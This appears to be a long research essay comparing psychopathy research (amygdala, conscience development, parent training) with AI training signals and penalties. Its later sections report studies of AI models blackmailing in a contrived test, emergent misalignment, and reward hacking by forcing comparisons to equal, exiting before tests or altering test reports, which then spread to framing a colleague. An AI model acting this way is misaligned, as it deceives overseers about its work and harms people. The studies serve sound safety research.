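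Some brain regions are so well connected that tracing connections from scattered points may lead to them, whatever the origin of those points. In the same way, if you pick French towns at random and trace their train connections, Paris will appear on nearly every list because so many lines run through it, even if the towns have nothing else in common.

According to *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), defenders of the method say they already test whether a map is specific to one condition, and that van den Heuvel's team did not. Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard reanalysed their own data and concluded that their maps passed this test. Van den Heuvel replies that no extra test can help when every map comes from the same set of connections.

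Van den Heuvel's criticism matters for the evidence that seems to support a psychopathy network. Dugré and De Brito's map had a correlation of 0.50 with one made from brain injuries that had led to antisocial behaviour. A 2025 preprint on brain structure, *Mapping the Structural Brain Network of Psychopathy*, reports a correlation of 0.93 with a network of the same kind. A correlation that high would be remarkable if the maps were independent, but it would also be expected if the criticism is right. It would be more convincing to show that the psychopathy map differs from maps made in the same way for migraine or stuttering.

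### Whether a scanner can detect fear learning in the amygdala

Testing for a weak amygdala response to learned fear requires healthy people to have a response strong enough to measure, and they may not. *Robust BOLD Responses to Faces But Not to Conditioned Threat* (Visser, Bathelt and colleagues, 2021) combined three experiments with 98 healthy volunteers. The volunteers saw pictures of two faces and two houses, and one picture of each kind sometimes ended in a shock. Several other regions responded more to the pictures that signalled a shock, but the amygdala responded more to the safe ones.

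A common explanation for such results is that the amygdala lies deep in the brain, near air-filled cavities that distort the signal. Visser and colleagues could rule this out because the same scans showed a strong amygdala response to faces compared with houses.

Radua, Savage and colleagues, in *Neural correlates of human fear conditioning and sources of variability*, then pooled brain scans of 2,199 people from nine countries. In the 1,888 healthy participants, the insula and the anterior cingulate responded clearly to the warning signal. The amygdala's response averaged only 0.12 standard deviations on the right and 0.13 on the left, and neither figure differed significantly from zero.

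If the true figure for healthy people is 0.12 and psychopathic men have no response at all, a study would need about 1,100 men in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Birbaumer's team, whose scans are among the best-known evidence for a faulty amygdala in psychopathy, had ten in each group. The larger response that Schultz's team measured in psychopathic prisoners is as doubtful as Birbaumer's result. Conditioning studies of this size cannot settle the dispute.

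Visser and colleagues cite evidence that fear conditioning is weaker in people with amygdala damage, so it would be wrong to conclude that people don't need the amygdala to learn fear. A brain scanner averages over huge numbers of nerve cells and could easily miss a response that only a few of them produce.

Scans are a fairer test of how the amygdala responds to faces, because healthy people's responses are strong enough to measure. This objection therefore doesn't apply to the weak response to fearful faces in young people with conduct problems. Marsh describes an analysis of 91 scanning studies in which the amygdala was the most active region when people saw signs of fear, though it was about as active for other emotions. It did not stand out when people were supposed to be afraid themselves, but Marsh objects that many of the pictures used to make them afraid, such as lava covering a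 road, were unpleasant rather than frightening.

Deming and Koenigs took a preliminary look at studies in which psychopathic adults did tasks with faces and other emotional material. They again found no sign of a weak amygdala, but had too few studies to be confident. *Amygdala fMRI*, a critical review of four kinds of research, questions more broadly whether scans of this region can still add anything to the study of emotion.

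### People who have lost the amygdala

Brain damage is a better test of cause than a scan, because it shows what people are like without the region. The best-known case is S.M., an American woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that has destroyed almost all of her amygdala on both sides.

S.M. has several of the problems that researchers report in psychopathy. In 1994 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she had trouble recognising fear in faces. She was neglecting the eyes and, like the boys in Dadds's experiment, did much better when the experimenters told her to look at them. In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues found that she could say which signal came before a loud horn but did not sweat when she saw that signal, much like Birbaumer's psychopathic men. When Justin Feinstein's team took her to a pet shop and a haunted house, she showed no fear in either place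 and kept asking to touch the shop's dangerous snakes.

Yet S.M. does not resemble a psychopath. Two clinical psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her brain damage saw her as a resilient survivor of a hard life. Other people with the same disease vary widely, but psychopathy is not a recognised result of it. Some fear also survives without the amygdala. In 2013, Feinstein and colleagues reported that breathing air rich in carbon dioxide made her and two other patients panic.

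S.M.'s case is strong evidence that a person can lose the amygdala, and most ordinary fear with it, without becoming callous. It is also a problem for Lykken's theory, because she probably had less fear of danger than almost anyone. But her case can't rule out an amygdala fault as one of several causes. Such a fault might lead to psychopathy only in combination with a strong appetite for reward or a violent home.

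Injury to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can produce behaviour closer to psychopathy than amygdala damage does. It may leave people irresponsible and tactless, a condition neurologists have called acquired sociopathy, but Deming and colleagues note that these patients rarely have the full set of psychopathic traits. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, found two patterns among brain injuries that had made people aggressive. *Traumatic brain injury, neurobiology of aggression and antisocial behavior* describes one as centred on the medial frontal lobe and the other on the temporal lobe, including the amygdala. Amygdala damage may therefore contribute to aggression in some people, but lesion network mapping is a disputed method, and people who become aggressive after a brain injury are not necessarily callous.

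### Timing and subregions

Blair could reply that S.M. lost her amygdala too late. She remembers being terrified of a dog when she was small, and the damage probably developed towards the end of childhood. By then she would have had years to learn from other children's crying.

This reply requires a further assumption, as the toy example shows. Suppose the boy with w = 1 has learned to value grabbing at −1, and disease then reduces his reaction to distress to w = 0.2. Each grab now has an outcome of 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, his first grab would raise the value to −0.2 and his second to 0.2, so he would soon be grabbing freely. He would stay restrained only if he never tried grabbing again, or if the disease had also stopped him from forming new links. The second possibility is reasonable in Blair's model, because the amygdala both produces the reaction and links it to the act. S.M.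 could then have kept the values she learned as a child because she could no longer unlearn them.

If so, researchers would need to study people who lost the amygdala in infancy, before they could learn much from anyone's distress. Such people are extremely rare, so the reply is hard to test.

Another reply is that psychopathy affects only part of the amygdala. In 2012 Caroline Moul, Simon Killcross and Mark Dadds proposed the differential amygdala activation model, in which the basolateral part is underactive while the central part is normal or overactive. S.M., who lost the whole structure, would then have a different condition from psychopathy. The model could also explain why psychopathic men learn a rule but struggle when it reverses, since animals with basolateral damage have similar trouble adjusting when a reward loses its value.

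A mixture of underactive and overactive parts of the amygdala might also produce contradictory scans, as Deming and Koenigs acknowledge. Poeppl's team found the decrease in the basolateral part, as the model predicts. But researchers usually blur scans by 5 to 8 mm before analysing them, so they can't conclude from two peaks less than 3 mm apart that one group measured the basolateral part and the other the central part.

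People with damage to the basolateral part alone offer a more direct test of the model, and the early results do not support it. In 2013 Jack van Honk and colleagues studied a few South Africans whose Urbach-Wiethe disease had spared the central part. In a game where players decide how much money to entrust to a stranger, they handed over nearly twice as much as healthy people, although they did not expect to get more back. If an underactive basolateral amygdala made people callous and manipulative, we would expect them to keep the money.

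## How children who fear punishment little acquire a conscience

S.M. lost most of her fear but did not become callous. Many toddlers are also hard to frighten, and most of them must still learn to behave decently, since only about 1% of adults are psychopathic. Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has spent decades studying how they learn this. She argues that a child who is not bothered by a scolding can still learn from a parent whose company he enjoys.

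Kochanska's studies focus on two parts of conscience: feeling bad after doing wrong, and keeping to rules when nobody is watching. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) describes how her laboratory measures the first. An experimenter shows a child an object she says is special to her and makes him promise to be careful. She has rigged the object, and it falls apart in his hands. She expresses mild regret and waits a minute, while researchers note whether he looks away, tenses up, confesses or apologises. Later she brings in an intact copy and reassures him.

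*Conscience grows on temperamental ground* (Bower, 1997) describes a guessing game that tests the second part. The child has three minutes alone to work out which animals are under pieces of cloth by touching them with one finger, without peeking.

The researchers judged fearfulness mostly by how children reacted to unfamiliar people, toys and situations. This measures fear of novelty, and a child who readily approaches a stranger might still dread being shouted at.

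### Gentle discipline or a warm relationship

Kochanska (1995), in *Children's Temperament, Mothers' Discipline, and Security of Attachment*, studied 103 toddlers aged 26 to 41 months. Fearful toddlers had adopted more of their mothers' rules when their mothers disciplined them gently, without asserting their authority. Fearless toddlers had adopted more of the rules when they were securely attached, meaning that they trusted their mother and turned to her for comfort.

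Kochanska (1997), in *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, followed these children to age 4 (99 remained) and age 5 (90 remained). Gentle discipline in toddlerhood predicted conscience at 4 in the fearful children. In the fearless children, a secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted conscience at both ages, although the overall pattern was weaker at 5.

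Kochanska and Aksan attribute the difference to how much each child worries. A quiet "please don't do that" makes a fearful child just uneasy enough to listen, but a fearless one hardly notices. If his mother got harsher until he did notice, he would be angry and blame her instead of himself. So he needs a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on worry.

Enjoyment seems to be part of that reason. In a later study from the same laboratory, children who got on well with their mothers in the first two years enjoyed their mothers' company more in the third, and those children behaved better at about 5. This held after the researchers allowed for earlier enjoyment and earlier behaviour. But Kochanska reports in *Pathways to conscience* that enjoyment explained only part of the link between a good early relationship and conduct, and none of the link with guilt. Something other than enjoyment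 may therefore explain how a good relationship leads a child to feel guilt.

Fearless children start at a disadvantage. In these studies, fearful toddlers showed more guilt over the broken object, and children with domineering mothers showed less.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The first follow-up, *Temperament as a moderator of pathways to conscience in children* (Fowles and Kochanska, 2000), replaced the fearfulness ratings with skin conductance at age 4 and found the same two routes to conscience. It links the findings in toddlers to those in psychopathic prisoners, whose skin responses were weak, but it is not an independent replication because it used the same children. Fowles and Kochanska suggest that the lovelessness Cleckley described in psychopathic people may be a sign that the second route has failed as well.

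Kochanska, Aksan and Joy (2007), in *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization*, studied two new samples, one of 106 mothers and children and one of 102 families that included fathers. In both, a good relationship with the mother predicted later good behaviour or a stronger sense of being a moral person in the relatively fearless children. A good relationship with the father had no such effect specific to these children. The interactions between parenting and fearfulness appeared only when the researchers measured both in the child's second year.

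Outside Iowa the results are less clear. Semel (2004), in *The Development of Early Conscience Among a Sample of Children*, studied 103 preschoolers who had been exposed to domestic violence. Secure attachment explained 25% of the variation in how well they regulated their own behaviour on one measure and 16% on another, which is a lot for this kind of research. Fearfulness made much less difference. Letting the effect of attachment vary with fearfulness explained a further 7% on one measure, and letting the effect of discipline vary with it explained about 4%. Among securely attached children, the fearful ones regulated themselves less well than the fearless ones. Semel counts this against Kochanska's model, but it could also mean that attachment helped the fearless children more, as Kochanska predicted.

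*Psychopathic Traits in Childhood* reports that children with warmer parents had a stronger conscience a year later and fewer psychopathic traits the year after that, whether or not they were fearless. The extra effect of fearlessness was marginal, and the paper's account of it is confusing. It reports that warmth mattered more "at lower levels of fearlessness" but treats this as agreeing with studies in which warmth mattered more for fearless children.

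Cornell and Frick (2007), in *The Moderating Effects of Parenting Styles in the Association Between Behavioral Inhibition*, report results that are a bigger problem for Kochanska's account. Preschool teachers nominated their boldest and most timid pupils, 44 bold children and 43 timid ones. The timid children showed more guilt and empathy whatever their parents did. The bold children showed less of both if their parents disciplined them inconsistently, but more guilt if their parents were authoritarian. Kochanska's account would suggest that authoritarian parenting makes bold children resentful instead.

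One possible explanation is that a fearless child may need very clear rules, which strict parents can provide without being cold or violent. Another is that the mothers rated both their own parenting and their children's guilt, and a mother who values obedience may be quicker to see guilt in a child who is staring at the floor.

I think the evidence is fairly good that warm relationships are associated with a stronger conscience in fearless children. It is much less clear that warmth matters more for them than for other children, or that firmness doesn't help them.

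### Two weak signals

If affection can make up for missing fear, the children at greatest risk should be those who feel little fear and take little pleasure in affection. Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner proposed this in 2019 as the sensitivity to threat and affiliative reward (STAR) model. They suggested that callous-unemotional traits come from low sensitivity to threat together with low affiliative reward, which is the pleasure of being close to other people.

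The toy example shows why it might take two faults. As before, an adult catches the boy half the time, so grabbing is worth 1 − 1.5f, where f is how strongly he fears a scolding. Suppose his mother hugs him if he waits his turn, and the hug is worth a, where a is how much he enjoys affection. The last column uses the softmax formula with β = 2.

| Fear of a scolding (f) | Enjoyment of affection (a) | Value of grabbing | Value of waiting | Chance of grabbing |
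|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 73% |

Only the last boy usually grabs the toy. The third boy likes it as much and fears the scolding as little, but his mother's hugs make waiting worth more to him than grabbing. Without the hugs, waiting is worth 0 to him and he grabs 80% of the time. A child can therefore miss this signal either because he doesn't enjoy affection or because nobody offers it.

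The example doesn't cover why he would wait when his mother is in another room, which is the hardest part to explain. Kochanska and Aksan argue that children who get on well with a parent become willing to adopt the parent's aims as their own. They found that toddlers who cooperated eagerly also followed rules better when alone.

Researchers measure young children's sensitivity to threat and affection by questioning parents or observing the children. The *STARS parent report* (2024) includes "Needs to be comforted during thunderstorms" for threat and "Likes to be picked up and swung around" for affection. Another threat item is whether the child can tell from a parent's tone of voice that the parent is upset, which seems to me to test how well the child reads people at least as much as sensitivity to threat.

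The most thorough test so far provides only half of the evidence needed to support the model. Broussard, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning*, used data on 978 children from poor rural areas of the United States. When the children were between 6 months and 4 years old, home visitors rated how fearful, friendly, cheerful, active and persistent they were. An experimenter also put on four increasingly frightening masks. When the children were 7, their caregivers rated their callous-unemotional traits.

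Children who were less friendly and cheerful became slightly more callous (standardised coefficient −0.14), but they did not have more symptoms of conduct disorder or ADHD. Fear made no detectable difference (−0.04). All 39 measures together predicted only 2% of the variation in callous-unemotional traits among children whose data the researchers had held back for testing. Low persistence was among the best predictors.

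That result counts against a theory of where callousness comes from, and it carries some weight because Waller and Wagner both co-wrote the paper. In the theory's defence, Broussard and colleagues argue that a scary mask differs from an angry parent, and that a child who ignored the visitor may have been shy rather than cold, which would mix up the two signals. Earlier studies did find that low fear and low affiliation preceded callous traits, though most followed preschoolers for only a year or two.

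The model may also apply to only some callous children. *Heightened Emotional Sensitivity* notes that callous children of the anxious, secondary type tend to be unusually sensitive to threat. Pooling them with the primary type would tend to hide a link between callousness and low fear.

### When cruelty is the reward

Other people's pain may attract some people, though the theories so far have treated it as a weak deterrent. In the toy example, grabbing was worth 1 − 2w to the boy, where w was his reaction to the girl's tears. If w is −0.2, he enjoys her tears and grabbing is worth 1.4. He would even have a reason to make her cry when there was no toy, since that would be worth 0.4, whereas an indifferent boy, with w at 0, would have no such reason.

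Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, asked 505 people online how much they enjoyed various kinds of social contact. People with more psychopathic traits agreed more with statements about enjoying cruelty, such as "I enjoy embarrassing others" (a correlation of 0.70 for the full cruelty scale), and less with statements about enjoying kindness and fairness (−0.45). In a second sample of 110 men, mostly students, the correlation with cruelty was 0.58, but the correlation with kindness weakened to −0.19 and was no longer significant. Only the affective traits were still linked to enjoying kindness less (−0.26).

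A correlation of 0.70 is very large for this field, so we should be suspicious of it. The psychopathy questionnaire measures whether people are callous and manipulative, and the other measures whether they enjoy being callous and using people, so the scores agree partly because the questions overlap. The correlation also doesn't show that people with high scores enjoy cruelty, since they may only dislike it less than everyone else does.

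Foulkes and colleagues also used a task that didn't rely on self-report. The men pressed a key as fast as they could to win points, shown as a pound sign in one version and as Facebook's thumbs-up in the other. Psychopathic traits did not predict their speed in either version. Men with more interpersonal traits, such as manipulativeness, were faster for the thumbs-up relative to the pound sign (correlations of about 0.3). This is weak evidence about what they find rewarding, because the points were worth nothing.

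Still, it fits with their answers about admiration, which men with more interpersonal traits said they enjoyed slightly more. A person can want admiration without wanting friendship, so "low social reward" is too broad a description of psychopathy. This distinction also matters for AI models that developers train on people's approval.

### Rewards and time-out in treatment

Parent training changes the signals a child receives, so it can test which ones work. David Hawes and Mark Dadds reported in 2005 on young boys with conduct problems whose parents learned to reward good behaviour and to use time-out, making the child sit apart for a few minutes. For boys with callous-unemotional traits, time-out worked less well than rewards.

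This looks like the laboratory games in which psychopathic men failed to learn from losses, but time-out is an unusual punishment because the child mainly loses company and attention. Both halves of the STAR model predict that it will fail, since a boy with little fear won't dread it and a boy who gets little from company won't miss much. If a boy gets little from company, the model also predicts that praise and hugs will fail. If rewards do work on these boys, it would be useful to know whether the hugs or the stickers are responsible.

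Callous traits seem to respond to treatment. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits among Children* describes a randomised trial of parent training at home with 66 families. Psychopathy scores in the trained group fell by 0.95 standard deviations, and the drop was nearly as large 20 months later. In a trial with 3- to 5-year-olds, callous-unemotional scores fell by 0.85 standard deviations. These figures compare children with themselves before treatment, so they include any improvement that would have happened without it, and the advantage over untreated children may be much smaller.

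Eva Kimonis and colleagues have adapted Parent-Child Interaction Therapy, an established treatment, for callous children by adding more warmth and rewards. *Out of Sync* explains that in the standard version, therapists first coach parents to enjoy playing with their child, then teach them to discipline consistently.

*Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits* reports on 3- to 7-year-olds who received the adapted version. Their callous-unemotional traits improved equally in anxious and non-anxious children. The anxious children improved faster on several measures of bad behaviour but lost some of those gains after treatment ended. The non-anxious children, whom the STAR model describes best, kept their gains.

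Affective empathy did not improve in either group. If that is right, the children learned to behave more considerately without being more moved by other people's feelings. In the toy example, this corresponds to the parents making waiting more rewarding without changing w. This is good for the children they play with, but it remains unclear how they would behave when nobody rewards them.

### Parents, children and shared genes

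Most of the evidence on warmth comes from observing families, and a mother and her child share half their genes. An affectionate mother may pass on her disposition to a daughter who would have grown up considerate even in a much colder home. Warmth and conscience would then be correlated without one causing the other.

Children also affect how their parents treat them. For example, it is easier to be warm to a child who hugs back. *Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems*, a study that followed 2,467 Spanish children for five years, found that fearless children later received less positive parenting and more punishment, and that this parenting predicted callous-unemotional traits and conduct problems. However, most of the indirect link between fearlessness and conduct problems ran through callous traits without involving parenting. Fanti, Mavrommatis and colleagues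 (2023), whose paper has the same main title, also found that warm parenting did not explain why fearless children developed conduct problems.

Neither result refutes Kochanska's claim that warmth changes how fearless children turn out. That claim can be true even if fearlessness doesn't make parents less warm. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of work on early conduct problems, describes a study of hers that fits the claim better. Warm, cooperative relationships predicted fewer later conduct problems in children who already had many callous-unemotional traits, but not in those who had few.

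Adoption studies help separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Broussard and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which adopted toddlers who showed little fear or affection at 18 months had more callous traits at 27 months, according to their adoptive mothers. These mothers had not passed on genes to the children, so an inherited disposition shared by mother and child can't explain the link. The child's own genes still could, as could the way adults react to a child who doesn't smile at them.

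Randomised trials deal with the genetic problem best, because a parenting course changes what parents do but not anyone's genes. However, parents learn to be warmer, more consistent and less harsh at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change matters. In the trial with 66 families, callous traits fell most where mothers became less harsh and more consistent, which supports better discipline as the explanation at least as much as affection. Parents also often rate the results, and a mother who has just learned to enjoy her son's company may judge him more kindly. To test Kochanska's idea properly, researchers would have to randomly assign the parents of fearless toddlers to training in warmth or training in discipline, then have a stranger hand each child a precious object that falls apart and observe the child's reaction.

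## Which of these signals AI training supplies

The developers of a language model choose every training signal, whereas researchers cannot easily give a family more warmth while keeping its discipline the same. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by changing these parameters in several stages, each with its own rule for what to change.

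### Predicting text and copying answers

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. If it gives the actual next token probability p, its loss is −log p, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. If a story reads "he took her toy and she cried", a model that gives "cried" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.7.

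For the model, the girl's tears are the correct prediction. They are not a punishment, because the model did not take the toy. The model can learn a lot from such stories about what upsets people and how others react. In human terms, this knowledge is closer to cognitive empathy than to affective empathy.

*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that pretraining nevertheless produces kind behaviour, through a mechanism that people lack. Someone who sees a stranger comfort a crying child learns a fact about the stranger, but copies the behaviour only if they want to. The boy with w = 0.2 could therefore watch other children being kind every day and still grab toys. A pretrained model, by contrast, will write comforting words once it has learned that they tend to come next.

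If Byrnes is right, the content of the text should matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers removed text about AI from some models' training data and gave other models invented documents about AI behaving well or badly. They then asked the models 4,174 questions about situations that invite deception and similar misconduct. The models' answers tended to match the AI behavior described in their training documents, which the paper calls "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". The experiment varied text about AI, so it doesn't show what a model learns from stories about victims.

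In the next stage, the model learns by the same method to imitate selected good replies to requests, written by people or by another model. A cruel reply becomes less likely only because other replies become more likely.

Choosing harmless examples does not guarantee a harmless model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through this stage but no reinforcement learning. The model resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test, and they traced this largely to the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of requests, removing the examples did not stop the blackmail, but having a different teacher answer the same requests did. They do not yet know which features of the remaining examples pass on the trait.

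### Preferences and ratings

Preference training adds a comparison. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score R such that

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the softmax formula with β = 1 and scores in place of expected outcomes. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a limit on how much it can change from the earlier version.

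Suppose a landlord asks for a letter to a tenant, and the model writes two equally polished drafts, one of which would cheat the tenant out of a deposit. If nine in ten judges object to the dishonest draft, its score ends up about 2.2 lower. If the judges look only at style, the scores are equal and the tenant's loss has no effect on them. Nobody asks the tenant in either case. The judge's objection therefore works more like an adult's scolding than like a victim's crying.

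Some developers give the judge written principles. The RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to the lecture, such a document is an input to training, not a statement of how the model will finally behave.

Users can also rate answers, for instance by clicking a thumbs-up. This is the closest AI training comes to a parent's approval of a child, but users are rating answers to their own requests. They have little reason to mark an answer down for the harm it would do to a stranger, and they may prefer flattery to the truth. Foulkes's results on admiration suggest that someone can want approval without caring about the people who give it.

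### An automatic check and a harm that nobody scores

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of software passes its tests. The basic policy-gradient update is

θ ← θ + η(r − r̄) ∇ log π(y | x)

The parameters are θ, the task is x, one attempt at it is y, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives that attempt. The attempt's score is r, and r̄ is the average score of all the attempts at the task. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the attempt more likely, and η (eta) sets the step size. The update makes attempts more likely if they score above average and less likely if they score below it. Engineers call r − r̄ the advantage, and it resembles the prediction error r − V, with an average in place of an expectation.

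Suppose a company asks a model to free up space on a server, and the scoring program checks only whether the space is free, giving 1 for success and 0 for failure. Of the model's eight attempts, two succeed by clearing out temporary files, two succeed by deleting a customer's only backup, and four fail. The average score is 0.5, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.5. The update therefore reinforces deleting the backup exactly as strongly as clearing the temporary files. Every number in the formula would be the same whether the customer lost a day's work or ten years' work.

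Now suppose the developers subtract a penalty, λ, from any attempt that deletes someone's data. (This λ belongs to the scoring rule, whereas the λ in the human learning models described how much a person minds a loss.) Deleting the backup scores 1 − λ and the average falls to 0.5 − 0.25λ, so the advantage of the shortcut is

(1 − λ) − (0.5 − 0.25λ) = 0.5 − 0.75λ

The update discourages the shortcut only if λ is greater than 2/3.

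| Attempt | Number | Advantage at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 2/3 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears temporary files | 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Deletes the backup | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Fails | 4 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

At λ = 0.5 the developers have halved the reward for the shortcut, and the update still encourages it.

The threshold depends on how often the model can succeed honestly. If s of n attempts use the shortcut and h succeed honestly, the threshold is 1 − h/(n − s). If five of the eight attempts had succeeded honestly and one had failed, any penalty above 1/6 would be enough. If none had succeeded honestly, the penalty λ would have to exceed 1, because every attempt without the shortcut would have failed. A fixed penalty is therefore least effective on the hardest tasks, where a human engineer would also be most tempted to take a shortcut.

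If the program catches only a quarter of the deletions, λ has to exceed 2.67 to discourage them on average. The deletions it misses still score 1, so the update also encourages whatever made them hard to catch.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves more generally that selection in a sandbox, a closed environment for training and testing, favours a policy that always takes the task action over every other policy. This holds whatever objectives the designers gave the agent, because selection acts only on what the agent does. The theorem gives the direction of the pressure, but how far a real model moves before training stops also depends on where it started.

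### What insensitivity would mean in a model

An arrest affects a burglar's later behaviour only if he minds it, connects it with the burglary and remembers it when he next has the chance to burgle. A penalty in training changes the model's parameters directly, whether or not anything in the model registers it as unpleasant. If the developers double the penalty's coefficient, λ, they double its contribution to the update.

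"Punishment insensitivity" in a language model can therefore occur without blunted feeling, either because the developers never scored the harm, as when λ = 0, or because they scored it but the lesson does not carry over to new situations. For example, a model penalized many times for deleting backups might still overwrite a customer's database.

| Signal | What people have | Counterpart in AI training | Difference |
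|---|---|---|---|
| Others' distress | An unpleasant reaction to a victim's fear or tears | A judge's objection to a harmful answer, or a penalty such as λ | The victim's distress affects training only if someone scores it |
| Anticipated punishment | Fear before the punishment arrives | A learned estimate of what will score badly | The estimate needs no fear, and may not restrain the model when nobody is scoring |
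| Loss after reversal | Losses that gradually lower the value of an old choice | New scores in further training | After training ends, the parameters stay fixed however badly things turn out |
| Affiliation or approval | Pleasure in the company and affection of particular people | Judges' preferences and users' ratings | The approval is for single answers and involves no lasting relationship |

A model in use has one disadvantage in reversal learning compared with the psychopathic prisoners, who were slow to switch but eventually did. Within a conversation, the model can read that its last command failed and try another, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters unless the developers train the model again.

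### Learning from mistakes alone

In mathematics, language models show nearly the opposite of the pattern attributed to psychopathic offenders, who are thought to learn well from rewards and badly from punishments. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two small models on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. A right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1. They trained one version of each model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones.

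Training on wrong answers alone improved the models whether they had one try at a problem or many, and it often matched standard methods that use both right and wrong answers. One model solved 94.0% of test problems on the first try after training on its wrong answers, compared with 93.9% after training with a standard method. Training on right answers alone did not improve that model. It improved the other model's first-try results, but when given more than eight tries, that model solved fewer problems than before training because its answers had become too similar.

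This follows from the formula for the update. Suppose a model is about to write a digit and gives the wrong digit 6 a probability of 50%, the right digit 7 a probability of 30%, the digit 2 a probability of 15%, and everything else 5%. If it writes 6 and gets −1, the update changes each digit's internal score by a proportional amount. The score for 6 falls in proportion to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the score for 7 rises in proportion to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the score for 2 in proportion to only 0.075. Most of the increase goes to the alternative that already had the highest probability. A reward for writing 7 would instead lower the scores of all the alternatives, including any that led to the right answer by another route.

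A penalty discourages a behaviour, and the model's earlier training largely determines what it does instead. Byrnes similarly describes the later stages of training as favouring some pretrained patterns over others, though he warns that this may stop being true as reinforcement learning grows. The influence of earlier training is fairly reassuring for a model trained on text about many decent people.

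Mathematics is an easy case, however, because a wrong answer always fails the check, whereas in other tasks a harmful shortcut can pass. Zhu and colleagues also used models that already knew a lot of mathematics, so the models had good alternatives when their wrong answers were penalized. The results do not show that penalties would work as well on a model that knows few harmless ways to do a task.

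### Bad training that spreads

Sometimes a model learns too broad a lesson from training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on intentionally insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in other ways too, including reinforcement learning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they connect it with features inside the model that represent a kind of character. On that reading, the model learns from the insecure code to play the sort of person who would write it.

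These experiments fit Blair's theory poorly. A boy who never learned from other people's tears should be indifferent to his victims, but Wang and colleagues describe the models' answers as stereotypically malicious, which suggests the models are imitating villains more than missing a signal. The order of events also differs, since in Blair's account a lack of concern leads to bad behaviour, whereas in these experiments training on bad behaviour came first.

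In November 2025 Anthropic reported that the same spread can start with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes how Anthropic's models learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments and then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not check this on Anthropic's models, so Golechha's team, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the study on four open models.

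The environments allowed three cheats. A model could make every comparison come out as equal, quit the program before the tests checked anything, or alter the test report. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, but the score still rewarded cheating. All four models learned to cheat in most of the runs.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The worst models from that version misbehaved 4 to 6% of the time on average across six tests of misalignment. In another version, where the models were first given invented documents about the cheats, one model averaged 12.8%. Most of that came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time; its rate on each of the others was 5.5% or less. A control model that could not cheat also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, which makes the increase harder to attribute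 to cheating.

It is still unclear why misbehaviour spreads in some models and not others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the spread also varies from question to question. The models' internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would later get bad answers, so earlier training seems to matter here too.

Rewarding good behaviour in one area can also improve behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of data for rewarding traits such as honesty and concern for human welfare to the ordinary training of an OpenAI model. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. When they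 rewarded these traits only in conversations about health, behaviour improved on other subjects too.

Of the evidence here, this comes closest to giving λ a positive value and seeing the lesson carry over. The result may depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open tools and reproduced the main results on one model, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

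### Behaving well for the grader

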